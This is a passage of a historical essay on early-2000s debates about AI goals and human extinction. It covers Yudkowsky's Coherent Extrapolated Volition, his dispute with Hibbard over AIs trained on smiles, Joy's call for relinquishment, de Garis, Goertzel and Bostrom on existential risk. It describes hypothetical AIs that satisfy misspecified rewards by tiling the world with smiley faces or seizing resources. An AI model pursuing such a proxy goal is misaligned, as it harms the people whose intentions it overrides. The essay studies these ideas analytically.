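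The evidence for late 2002 is thinner. A reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* commented that, as far as they remembered, most of this had happened about a year earlier. Under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another reader quoted a post of 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky offered his ideas for enhancing human intelligence to anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year on it. He also wrote that humanity wasn't paying enough attention and that computers kept getting faster. The reader couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wrote the post before or after the realisation, and it would fit either. The texts do show that he thought moral convergence probable in April 2001 and had abandoned that view by May 2004.

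### Coherent extrapolated volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky had a new answer to what an AI should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he says it is harder to design any lasting goal that doesn't accidentally wipe out humanity than to decide what the goal should be. An AI that works for a reward button might fill the solar system with records of its own reward, and one trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

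Yudkowsky explains his proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Box A is Fred's decision, but Yudkowsky calls box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. The AI would estimate the volition of everyone alive by modelling their minds in as much detail as it needed and working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together. Fred might also want to kill Steve out of hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by the idea once he had outgrown the hatred, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

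The AI would act where people's volitions agree, taking into account how strong and consistent each one is. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves had an 80% chance of adoring cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow, that would be a good reason to protect existing cheesecakes but not to fill everyone's life with cheesecake. If the volitions turned out too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely or call a programmer.

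Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky demoted the whole scheme to a starting point, from which the AI would ask what humanity would like to replace it with. He expected that he had made mistakes, and a bad rule might be hard to remove if that required a compromise with its supporters.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, programmers would have no more say over the AI's goals than anyone else. He imagined al-Qaeda members who had solved the technical problems and were sincerely afraid of making a mistake. He would advise them not to write their own beliefs into the AI, so he reasoned that he had to follow the same advice. He also objected to short lists of moral principles because people have hundreds of drives, and an AI that served ten of them perfectly would do so at the expense of the rest. He later developed this argument in "Value is Fragile".

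The scheme did not make human survival a fixed requirement. Yudkowsky put the defence of humans first among his motives, and the AI would take people's wish to live into account, but he deliberately left out a bill of rights. He guessed that humanity would add one at the first revision, and said that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. Survival now depended on what people themselves would want after reflection, rather than on what a superintelligence discovered to be right, as it had in the Principles. As a further precaution, a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the programmers set the AI running permanently.

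Christian Rovner objected that 80% of humanity might agree to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky accepted this as a real possibility and gave a worse example, in which a selfish majority lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He saw no way to rule this out in advance without the programmers taking over the world. But elsewhere in the essay he says that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision, and that the programmers' choices about how to extrapolate may have enormous effects. It isn't obvious why programmers should be allowed to decide that people's wish to be better counts, but not to forbid torture.

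Hanson later objected to the plan as a whole. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he said that many people would see an attempt to put the world under such an AI as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it.

The plan partly resembles Bostrom's proposal of December 1998, which also relied on a superintelligence to work out what people had meant and let them overrule its laws democratically, but Yudkowsky credited Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* with starting him on the idea.

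He thought speculating about what humanity would choose was dangerously enjoyable when the Earth was "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces", so he began charging SL4 subscribers for it. They could still point out problems for free, but arguing about the outcome required a donation to the institute of $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

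### Whether an AI should favour humans

In the Principles, Yudkowsky had imagined that a Friendly AI might respect the choices "of all sentient minds". By 2004 he proposed to start with only the billions of humans then alive and let the majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He suggested that future people might look back on keeping chimpanzees in cages as a crime, and he wanted the extrapolation to catch moral errors of that kind. But a chimpanzee's interests would count only if humans, on reflection, wanted them to.

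Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted machines to value human happiness. His plan met the opposite complaint, that it was too partial to humans. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a long message to SL4, Hibbard (2003) listed the objections he had met and answered each one. One was that his values were "too specific to humans" and that an AI should have "universal altruism". He didn't say who held this view or why. Its supporters may have thought that suffering is equally bad whoever suffers, or that a mind able to reshape the world shouldn't inherit its makers' loyalties.

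Hibbard answered that no set of values can give everyone what they want. He argued that an AI that looks after wider interests than human welfare may therefore act against humans, and in the extreme case might destroy them for being violent and xenophobic. He wrote that some people thought this might be right, but that he could not support any AI that might do it. He also thought that a machine could not understand a phrase like "universal altruism" until it had learned much from experience, and that it would need simpler values to guide that learning.

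His practical point applies to *Creating Friendly AI* as well as to the altruists, since the AI has to act on something before it understands its goal. The trade-offs are also less one-sided than he suggested. A machine that cares only about human happiness will sacrifice other minds whenever that makes people happier, and its supporters would have to accept this, just as the altruists accept the risk to humans.

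### Hibbard and the smiley faces

Hibbard had published his plan in 2001 in a computer graphics journal. Machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic values, so that their primary emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans". In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, Yudkowsky quoted this passage as an example of a fatal mistake. He asked whether a superintelligence with such values would cover the galaxy in microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

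Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would not be fooled by something that any person can see through. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered on 6 June that this misunderstood the danger. He argued that training determines what the AI values, and that nobody asks it to check its code for mistakes. Early on, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, the trainers' "frantic frowns" are far too few to outweigh them.

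Six days later, in a second message under the same title, Yudkowsky (2006) separated telling two things apart from putting them in the right categories. Any computer can tell a person from a smiley face, because the images differ. Whether they belong in the same category depends on the rule the machine has learned, and several rules may fit its training equally well. His example can be set out like this:

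| What the AI sees | Rule A: a smiling human | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 human smiles | Yes | Yes |
| Training: 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars | No | No |
| Later: 2 new human smiles | Yes | Yes |
| Later: 3 molecular smiley faces | No | Yes |
| Later: 13 other things, including galaxies and nanofactories | No | No |

The rules agree on all fifteen training examples, so no amount of reward or punishment on those examples can separate them. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways of sorting the eighteen later items into "yes" and "no", and the training labels are consistent with every one. Which one the AI uses depends on its built-in tendencies. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, possibly a legend, in which the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks and it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. He wrote that a network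 the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if it had been trained on the same pictures.

Hibbard had already changed his plan. In a 2004 paper he proposed that the machine should keep learning what humans and happiness are, and that its reward should be the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no important difference, because the machine could then fill space with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

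In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied on 15 June that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicted itself because it needed a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human. He argued that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it valued agreeing with them. He had never said that the machine would use a simple neural network, and he thought it unfair to judge reinforcement learning (learning by reward) in general by the failure of one method.

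Hibbard was probably right that a superintelligence would know what people mean by "human". But his reply depends on the last condition, that somebody makes the machine value real agreement from real people rather than whatever signal stood for agreement during its training, and he didn't explain how to do that. Bostrom had made a related point to Yudkowsky in 1998, that a mind may know what is good without caring about it. Yudkowsky showed that training examples alone can't guarantee the right rule, but not that a machine would be likely to learn the wrong one, or that people who kept correcting it would always be too late.

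They also argued about fairness. Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to quote the 2004 paper, because he had repudiated fixed values, but Yudkowsky preferred the clearer passage from 2001 and offered a footnote. Yudkowsky admitted that he would dislike seeing *Creating Friendly AI* used in the same way, but thought it would be legitimate. He couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, apart perhaps from one standard piece of mathematics. He also said he had mistakenly believed for some years that a machine is stupid if it misses what its programmers wanted. Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the quarrel in *Magical Categories* and quoted Hibbard's verdict that Yudkowsky had a "preference for drama over reason".

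Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard seemed to think Friendly AI was fairly easy in theory and the main difficulty was political. Hibbard did want governments involved. In his 2003 message, he said that the institute and most SL4 members favoured leaving AI unregulated, and he put the probability that this would lead to unsafe AI close to 1. He expected the first really intelligent machines to be decades away, and thought regulation before then would do more harm than good. He predicted that once machines began to surprise people, voters would demand action, and designers would have to satisfy inspectors that their AIs were safe.

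The obvious objection to regulation was that it would slow down careful projects and let a careless one finish first. Hibbard answered that an outlaw project would have to hide its computers and staff, while the American government, with a defence budget of about $400 billion a year, could pay for a safe one on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He had no good answer for countries that refused to regulate, and could only hope that democracy would spread and that democratic countries would build superintelligence first.

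Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, thought the disagreement was really about speed. Regulators and reviewers can help if machines improve gradually over years, but not if one program becomes vastly more capable before outsiders notice. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, while Goertzel expected a shorter gap. Even after his reversal, Yudkowsky did not support regulation. In his 2008 memoir, he still thought he had been mostly right to doubt that governments could do anything sensible about Friendly AI, but by then he had also lost much of his faith in science and private industry.

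## The argument reaches the public: Joy, de Garis and Goertzel, 2000–2005

In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the cover story of *Wired* for April 2000, Bill Joy told a general audience that people should stop some of the research that list members hoped for. Joy was a programmer whose work many of the Extropians used every day. He was also co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which made many of the computers behind the early web. He spent six months on the article. Markoff (2000) called him "an unlikely prophet", since the computer industry rarely criticised itself.

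### Joy's case for giving up research

Joel Garreau reported in the Washington Post that Joy's main claim was that "something like extinction" was possible within two generations. A subscriber forwarded the report to SL4 on 12 March. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce something that copies itself. He told Garreau that such a thing would be as hard to recall as mosquitoes, which multiply and become immune when people attack them. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, but he expected these technologies to be within anyone's reach, so he feared "rogue individuals" more than rogue states. The Christian Science Monitor's *Our changing face* (2000) reports that he told a conference in Maine later that year that making the technologies so widely available would be like giving everyone on a plane a button that could crash it.

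In this comparison, the danger grows with the number of people who have a button. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it in any given year. If a thousand people have one, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. If ten million do, somebody is almost certain to press it in the first year.

Joy took his expectations about robots from people who looked forward to them. He had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he came across a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with home-made bombs. Kaczynski argued that people might come to depend on machines until turning them off "would amount to suicide", even if people never surrendered power and machines never seized it. Joy was horrified to find that he largely agreed. Michna (2001) quotes the same argument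 in *Transition*, a lecture to transhumanists in Berlin. Joy also took from Moravec's *Robot* the claim that a species seldom survives meeting a superior competitor. He found Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts credible but drew the opposite conclusion about whether to go ahead.

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, but he was vague about how it would work. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop the progression, Joy said that Sun's people were tool builders, and then, "I'm trailing off here."

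### What the Extropians made of it

On 13 March, Smith (2000) told the Extropians in *The Future Doesn't Need Us* that Joy's essay was thoughtful and "quite anti-extropian", because Joy believed people could and should prevent the end of humanity. Smith expected an overwhelming majority of the public, "a powerful majority", to side with Joy once they understood the issue.

An unnamed subscriber answered about three hours later that it depended on what Joy meant by the end of humanity. No Extropian wanted mindless machines to consume the world or a laboratory accident to kill everyone. But subscribers accepted that humanity might cease to be biological, and some, like Moravec, accepted that everyone now living might die. The writer thought most people would not fight "tooth and nail" to stop their children from pushing them off the Earth prematurely, and blamed "mindless genetic programming"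 for their different attitude to machines. The comparison fails because most people would resist if their children tried to get rid of them early.

In November, Finney asked what Joy's title, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," meant. He pointed out that people had wiped out the dodo, yet nobody would say that the future didn't need the dodo. He thought the title made more sense if it meant that machines would carry on humanity's work. The title was ambiguous, because an engineered plague would leave humanity with no successor, while Moravec's robots would be one. Someone could therefore share Joy's fear of the plague and still welcome the robots.

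Max More was less patient with Joy, accusing him in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on the subject. In a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), he called relinquishment unethical. Yudkowsky wrote early in 2001 that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but that his remedies were unworkable.

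*Wired* printed responses from 85 readers in its July issue. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a subscriber was disappointed that most were favourable, having expected them to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here". People who write to magazines are a poor sample of the public, but *Wired* usually celebrated technology, so its readers' favourable responses give Smith's prediction some support.

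### The Stanford symposium

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought Joy together with Moravec and Kurzweil at Stanford University on 1 April 2000 for an event called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Leitl (2000) passed the announcement on to the Extropians. An attendee who wrote about the event for The Integrity Papers (2000) estimated that 700 to 800 people came.

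| Speaker | Known for | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Reading machines for the blind | Human-level machines are coming soon, and will improve life |
| Hans Moravec | Mobile robots | Robots will get there in thirty or forty years, and nobody can stop them |
| Bill Joy | Sun Microsystems | Give up dangerous technologies or face catastrophe |
| Ralph Merkle | Nanotechnology | Develop it first, before people with worse aims do |
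| John Holland | Genetic algorithms | Progress will be slow without a better theory of intelligence |
| John Koza | Genetic programming | The computing needed is enormous; some support for Joy |
| Kevin Kelly | Editing *Wired* | Machines will fill many niches, but none will replace humans completely |
| Frank Drake | The search for alien signals | Spoke mainly about that search |

Mike Linksvayer, a subscriber in the audience, sent the Extropians a long and often rude report three days later. In *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* (2000), he noted that Hofstadter had invited nobody who thought intelligence required a biological brain. The speakers therefore argued about how soon machines would match people and whether to abandon dangerous research, but not about whether a machine could ever think.

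Holland compared AI to fusion power, which had consumed billions of dollars over five decades without a good enough theory. Koza reported that his programs needed about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary computer, to learn something equivalent to one second of brain activity. Linksvayer thought this proved little, because once one program has learned a skill, anyone can copy the program.

As Linksvayer remembered it, Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30–50%, "presumably with no posthuman successor". Linksvayer agreed that extinction was possible and many of Joy's concerns were valid, but suspected him of scaremongering for fame. He found Merkle, who answered Joy with wisecracks, both "right" and "extremely annoying". Merkle's one technical proposal was the "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines receive their instructions from outside and so can't reproduce on their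 own. Linksvayer pointed out that someone could broadcast bad instructions. He thought it would be safer to build machines that do one task a set number of times and then "die".

Moravec gave Joy a fuller answer in his talk, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He said that the knowledge of how to make dynamite has spread everywhere, yet society has learned to contain the people who misuse it, much as bodies evolved immune systems. An engineered disease might do considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people would work on a cure as had made the disease. He also thought competition between companies made the chance of stopping these technologies "essentially zero". The immune system analogy works for threats that leave most people alive to respond, but Joy was worried about one that might not. As a last resort, Moravec proposed that people become non-biological, since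 a robot can't catch a virus, but that was the change Joy wanted to avoid.

Hofstadter himself asked who "we" would be by the end of the century. By More's account to the list, he had urged Hofstadter the day before to take up the problem of identity. On the panel, either Moravec or Kurzweil compared a mind to a pattern in a river, which persists while the water changes. Moravec also suggested that consciousness might be an interpretation of a pattern, so that an observer who knew what to look for might find it in rocks. This view is awkward for someone who wants to build mind children, because if rocks already contain minds, it is hard to say why creating a robot or losing a person would matter.

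Spike Jones, another subscriber who attended, thought Joy did admirably before a "hostile audience" and had strong arguments that needed an answer. Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read a spoof press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development, and everyone laughed. About half an hour later, according to The Integrity Papers, Kurzweil conceded that pursuing absolutely everything at full speed was probably naive.

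### De Garis: Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher, spent much of the 1990s in Japan trying to evolve electronic circuits into an artificial brain. He expected people to kill one another over whether to build machines that might replace humanity, and he described this conflict in essays and interviews before publishing *The Artilect War* in 2005. An "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is a machine so much more intelligent than people that he called it godlike. In his account, "Cosmists" want to build artilects and regard this as humanity's highest purpose, even at the risk of extinction. "Terrans" think no purpose could justify that risk and are prepared to fight to stop artilects from being built.

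His argument for war runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics allows machines trillions of trillions of times as capable as a brain, and commercial and military rivalry will push people towards building them.
2. Nobody can guarantee that an artilect will tolerate humans.
3. Terrans must therefore stop the Cosmists before the first artilect exists, because afterwards it will be too late.
4. Cosmists will see this coming and arm themselves.
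5. With the weapons of the late twenty-first century, the war will kill billions.

De Garis himself was torn. He kept trying to build artificial brains while warning the public where such work might lead, and he was relieved that he would probably die before the war. In the end he counted himself a Cosmist, because he could not bear the thought of humanity never building godlike machines.

De Garis's step from disagreement to war is weak. A war requires two sides with armies, and the Cosmists might be only a few thousand engineers, whom a government could stop with inspectors and police, as Hibbard had proposed. Rival states could go to war if they took opposite sides, but a state is more likely to want the machines for its own protection than out of devotion to the cosmos. That would make the conflict similar to Vinge's arms race. De Garis reached his figure of billions of deaths partly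 by projecting the rising death tolls of past wars, although no war since 1945 has come near the toll of the Second World War.

De Garis's forecast also depends on the public recognising the danger in time. If a program could pass from near-human to superhuman intelligence within hours, as Yudkowsky thought likely, the Terrans might never get the chance to organise. And if somebody found a way to guarantee that artilects would be safe, most Terrans would have nothing to fight about. The forecast therefore depends heavily on de Garis's view that such minds would be too complex for anyone to give that guarantee.

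### Goertzel: joy, growth and choice

Ben Goertzel wanted superhuman AI as much as any Cosmist, but in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) he attacked the Extropians for combining transhumanism with a libertarianism that lacked compassion. He recalled suggesting on their mailing list in the mid-1990s that compassion was a universal value. He received some flames and "impassioned Ayn Rand-ish refutations", and he didn't pay to stay on the list when his free month ended.

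Goertzel's most damaging evidence against the Extropians was a 1993 exchange between Moravec and the critic Mark Dery. Asked about the social effects of robots, Moravec said it didn't matter what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". When Dery refused to compare extinct reptiles with people at the bottom of society, Moravec replied, "But I would." Goertzel conceded that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. He also described a friend, the programmer Sasha Chislenko, who argued half-jokingly that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay should suffocate, yet was unfailingly generous in person. Goertzel imagined despots of the far future selling air by the cubic metre and quoting the Extropians to justify it. His complaint was fair, because Max More's principles would forbid killing a neighbour but not charging him for air. Goertzel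 took comfort in the group's obscurity and saw very little risk of its ideas dominating the future.

In February 2004, Goertzel (2004) set out his alternative in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He used "Transcension" for any fundamental change in the nature of mind, fast or slow, and asked what would make it a good one. He argued that happiness alone is not enough, because the universe might end up as one "universal orgasm" with no thought in it. He therefore added growth, an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. But humans are far from maximally happy, and he admitted that under a rule of happiness and growth they are "basically begging to be transcended". So he added choice, and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth.

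The table shows how the principles he discussed apply to an invented case in which villagers refuse to give up their land to a machine that would be far happier and more creative than they are.

| Principle | What it asks for | What happens to the villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Joyous Growth | Happiness and growth | The machine replaces them |
| Voluntary Joyous Growth | Happiness, growth and choice, weighed together | Their refusal counts, but enough happiness and growth can outweigh it |
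| Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism | Choice first; happiness and growth settle conflicts | They are safe if the machine can go elsewhere, and otherwise probably lose |
| Human Preservationism | Survival of the human race above all | They stay human, even if they later want to change |
| Friendly AI, as of 2001 | Benefit to humans | The machine leaves them alone or helps them |

The second row is Goertzel's preferred principle. When two wills conflict, he would side with the being whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. Humans would therefore have the least protection when they most needed it, against a machine with a much greater capacity for both.

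Yudkowsky's Friendly AI places more weight on human survival than this principle does. Goertzel cared about humanity because people express joy, growth and freedom, and he thought that passing these on mattered more than whether the human race "continues for millions of years". Yudkowsky, at least in 2001, treated not killing off humans as close to a requirement.

They also disagreed about which goals would last. Goertzel suspected that an AI which kept rewriting itself would be more likely to keep an abstract principle than a rule as specific as "Don't kill humans". He thought the best candidates were "attractors", patterns that many different systems tend to fall into. He had no experiments to support this and said that only work with simple self-modifying AIs could test it. Even if he was right, bad goals could last too, since by his own account a lust for power is simple and abstract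 enough to survive. He doubted that an AI would acquire one unless somebody programmed it in, whereas Yudkowsky had decided by then that an AI with almost any goal might take everything it could reach.

Goertzel also objected to building an AI on what people wish they were. Most people think belief in God is a good part of human nature, so the AI would inherit that belief, which he considered harmful. One could instead ask what wiser people would wish, but then somebody has to define wisdom. Three months later, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed this alternative and left the programmers to define wisdom.

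Goertzel praised what he called the "Tao of Speciecide", in which a species recognises that its time has come and ends itself gracefully. He immediately added that he was being "intentionally outrageous" and would never act against his own species. His principle permits extinction only if the species wants it, but he didn't say what should happen if most people chose extinction and the rest did not.

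In practice Goertzel was more cautious than the Cosmists. He wanted researchers to experiment with AIs below the human level, explain the results to the public, and then choose between an "AI Buddha" and an "AI Big Brother". The Buddha would improve itself without limit in pursuit of joy, growth and choice. Big Brother would be only somewhat smarter than people and would not improve itself. It would prevent dangerous research by watching everyone, perhaps even scanning their brains, which amounts to having a machine enforce the relinquishment Joy proposed. Goertzel disliked the idea of Big Brother but thought it might prove the best option.

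Goertzel doubted that anyone could promise people an unchanged life on Earth after a Transcension. That left its builders with the options of lying about the risk, persuading people to accept it, or going ahead against most people's will, and he chose persuasion.

### The case for extinction and a humanist reply

Gregory Paul, an evolutionary biologist, and Earl Cox, an AI specialist, had no such hesitation about the end of the biological species. "First we suffer, then we die," they wrote in *Beyond Humanity* (1996), calling this "the great human dilemma". They expected "a better and more competitive organism" to crowd people out, but insisted that humanity would lose only its existence "as a biological life form", since minds could continue in machines.

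Their argument depends on people moving into the machines, because being crowded out by a competitor doesn't make suffering and death any easier to bear. The extinction of the biological species is a transformation for those who move but death for those who can't or won't, and the promise of immortality for others does not justify those deaths.

The political scientist Charles Rubin responded to Paul and Cox, Moravec, and Kurzweil in "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature" (*The New Atlantis*, 2003). He called them all "extinctionists", though Kurzweil, for one, hoped that people would live on as software. Rubin mainly argued that this hope is confused, because a mind with perfect memory, new senses and a far faster experience of time would have so little in common with the person it came from that "we" would not be there to enjoy the benefits. He compared the two to an adult and the baby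 in an old photograph, whom the adult recognises as himself only because other people say so.

The photograph also counts against Rubin's argument, because few people think that the baby died or that its parents were wrong to want it to grow up. He is more persuasive on what the new minds would care about. Moravec hoped that curiosity would lead them to recreate their ancestors, but curiosity is a human trait, and minds that redesign themselves may not keep it. Rubin suggested that "any sufficiently advanced benevolence may be indistinguishable from malevolence". He also noted that Kurzweil expected the machines to use about half of their computing power for security, which does not suggest a peaceful world.

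Rubin also did not accept that evolution requires the change. He argued that humanity will die out some day, but that nothing in evolutionary theory requires it to commit suicide, and that intelligence is only one of the qualities people have reason to value. He admired the clarity of the inhabitants of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, who destroy most of their machines to preserve themselves. But he didn't recommend their policy, because he thought computers were so useful that limiting their power was not a promising approach. He wanted people to recover a better understanding of human life, so that fewer would find the offer tempting.

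Rubin illustrated this with a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies and, offered whatever he wants, asks to go on being a carter in the World to Come. He used it to ask whether everyone wants a better mind and a body that never fails, or only people like Moravec and Kurzweil. The story gives a good reason not to force the change on anyone, but it doesn't show that the machines' lives would be worth less than the carter's. Rubin said only that nobody had reason to assume the machines would be morally better.

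## What would be lost: Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson on the value of successors, 2002–2016

Bill Joy had asked people to give up dangerous technologies. In 2002 Nick Bostrom, by then at Oxford, published a definition under which giving them up for good could itself be a catastrophe. Over the next fourteen years he, Yudkowsky and Hanson turned the lists' arguments about replacement into philosophy and economics. All three thought it made little moral difference whether a mind ran on neurons or silicon. They disagreed about what would make a successor's existence worth anything and how hard people should try to control what it became.

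### Whose extinction counts

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He classed a stolen car as personal and endurable, genocide as local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer as global and endurable. An *existential risk* is both global and terminal. He defined it as one where the bad outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

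Human beings don't appear in this definition. Machines built on Earth would also be Earth-originating, so humanity could die out without an existential disaster if it left successors who went on to do well. Bostrom was not consistent about this, since he also described an existential risk as one that threatens "humankind as a whole". A 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, treats the two as rival definitions. In a footnote, Bostrom explained "posthumanity" as a society of enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become". Uploads would fit that description, but it is less clear that a mind designed from scratch would.

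He divided existential disasters into four kinds, borrowing two of the names from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends.

| Kind | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Someone releases self-copying robots that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | Humans survive but can never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress |
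| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but achieves only a sliver of what is desirable | The first upload to become superintelligent keeps everyone else from following |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses what people value | Competition wears away its core values |

Bostrom classed permanent relinquishment as a crunch. He preferred to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and he counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because it could help against other dangers. The shriek in the table resembles the outcome the Extropians had argued about with den Otter in 1999. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of some existential disaster below 25%.

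One of his bangs depends on the second half of the definition. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The calculator came from Earth and is extremely intelligent, so in a sense Earth-originating intelligence has survived. It is a disaster because a calculator is such a poor use of that intelligence's potential. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence again among the shrieks, and admitted there that nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable. His definition allows for good successors but includes no description of what one would be like.

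### The price of a delay

Bostrom next tried to estimate how large the potential was. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could build computers around its stars and run simulated people on them:

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ people

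If a life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Readers who doubt that a person can exist in a computer may instead assume ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss is then more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives every second.

These figures look like an argument for building everything as fast as possible. Bostrom thought they were an argument for caution, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause would last for decades at most. Suppose that a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years. Lowering the risk of never settling it by one percentage point then gains, on average,

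0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

of flourishing. It would be worth waiting up to ten million years for that improvement. In 1998 he had asked Yudkowsky to consider waiting one.

The conclusion depends on counting people who will never exist if things go wrong. On a "person-affecting" view, we have duties mainly to people who are alive now or who will exist in any case. Extinction would then be bad because it would cut perhaps forty years from each of six billion lives, a terrible loss, but comparable to world poverty or disease. Someone who holds this view may still hope that a few people now alive will reach the stars, and even a 1% chance of living for billions of years could be worth a great deal to them. But they would have to be alive when the technology arrived, so they have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age, and have more reason to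 want the technology developed quickly.

The larger sum gives an overwhelming reason to keep intelligent life going, but almost no reason to object if machines kill everybody and then fill the supercluster with lives just as good. The six billion people alive in 2003 were a negligible fraction of 10³⁸, and the calculation doesn't depend on who the simulated people's ancestors were. Bostrom didn't draw that conclusion, and in 1998 he had argued for sparing people, but he needs some further principle to avoid it. Later writers have mostly dropped his original point about delay. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for effective altruists, they typically use the phrase for what would be lost if the expansion failed or went badly.

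### A rich society with nobody in it

The calculation assumes that somebody is living each life. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) described how a thriving civilisation might come to contain nobody.

Bostrom's story begins with uploads living in an economy much like the one Hanson had described in 1994. Engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload who needs to do her accounts can then rent an arithmetic module. She can do the same for language, and eventually for decisions about her own life. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, slowly lose business to those who don't. In the end there may be no work left that a whole human-like mind does best. The economy consists of modules trading with each other, some of them in vast colonies far more intricate than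 a brain. Possibly none of them is conscious. Bostrom wrote that such a society could be enormously rich, but "there would be nobody there to benefit from it".

He objected to the kind of machine that replaces biological humans in this story, but was careful to say that the replacement itself is not the loss, a point on which he agreed with Finney. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They have no jokes, friendships or games, because these take time and earn nothing.

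Bostrom argued that jokes and games could lose their usefulness even though evolution produced them, because they may have been useful as display. Dancing or telling a good story shows off health and wit, much as a peacock's tail shows off the bird's health. Uploads that reproduce by copying don't need to attract a mate, and an auditor could inspect their minds directly, just as a bank checks a borrower's financial statements instead of looking for an expensive watch.

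He also denied that life's long record of progress is a reason to expect more of it. If life died out early on 99.9% of planets, observers on the remaining 0.1% would still look back on unbroken progress. If the modules win because they are fitter, that doesn't make them more deserving. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, and nobody would call that good. This is a strong reply to Paul and Cox, who had welcomed the prospect of a fitter competitor displacing people.

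The older, conscious minds might have a secure income and keep their numbers while their share of the wealth shrank towards nothing. Bostrom still called this a disaster, because the efficient minds would use up matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives.

Bostrom proposed taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their consciousness and their hobbies. But a country with such a tax would fall behind countries without one, so he concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could make the policy last. It might be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or even a self-enforcing moral code. However, an authority strong enough to stop evolution from going wrong could also make its mistakes permanent, and two years earlier he had listed a stable world government with mistaken convictions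 among his shrieks.

Bostrom said only that such a future is possible and that nobody has good grounds for confidence either way. The argument cannot support much more than that, because nobody knows what consciousness contributes to a mind's work, so it is hard to say whether competition would remove it. The milder version needs fewer assumptions, since people already give up leisure to keep ahead of rivals.

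### One missing value

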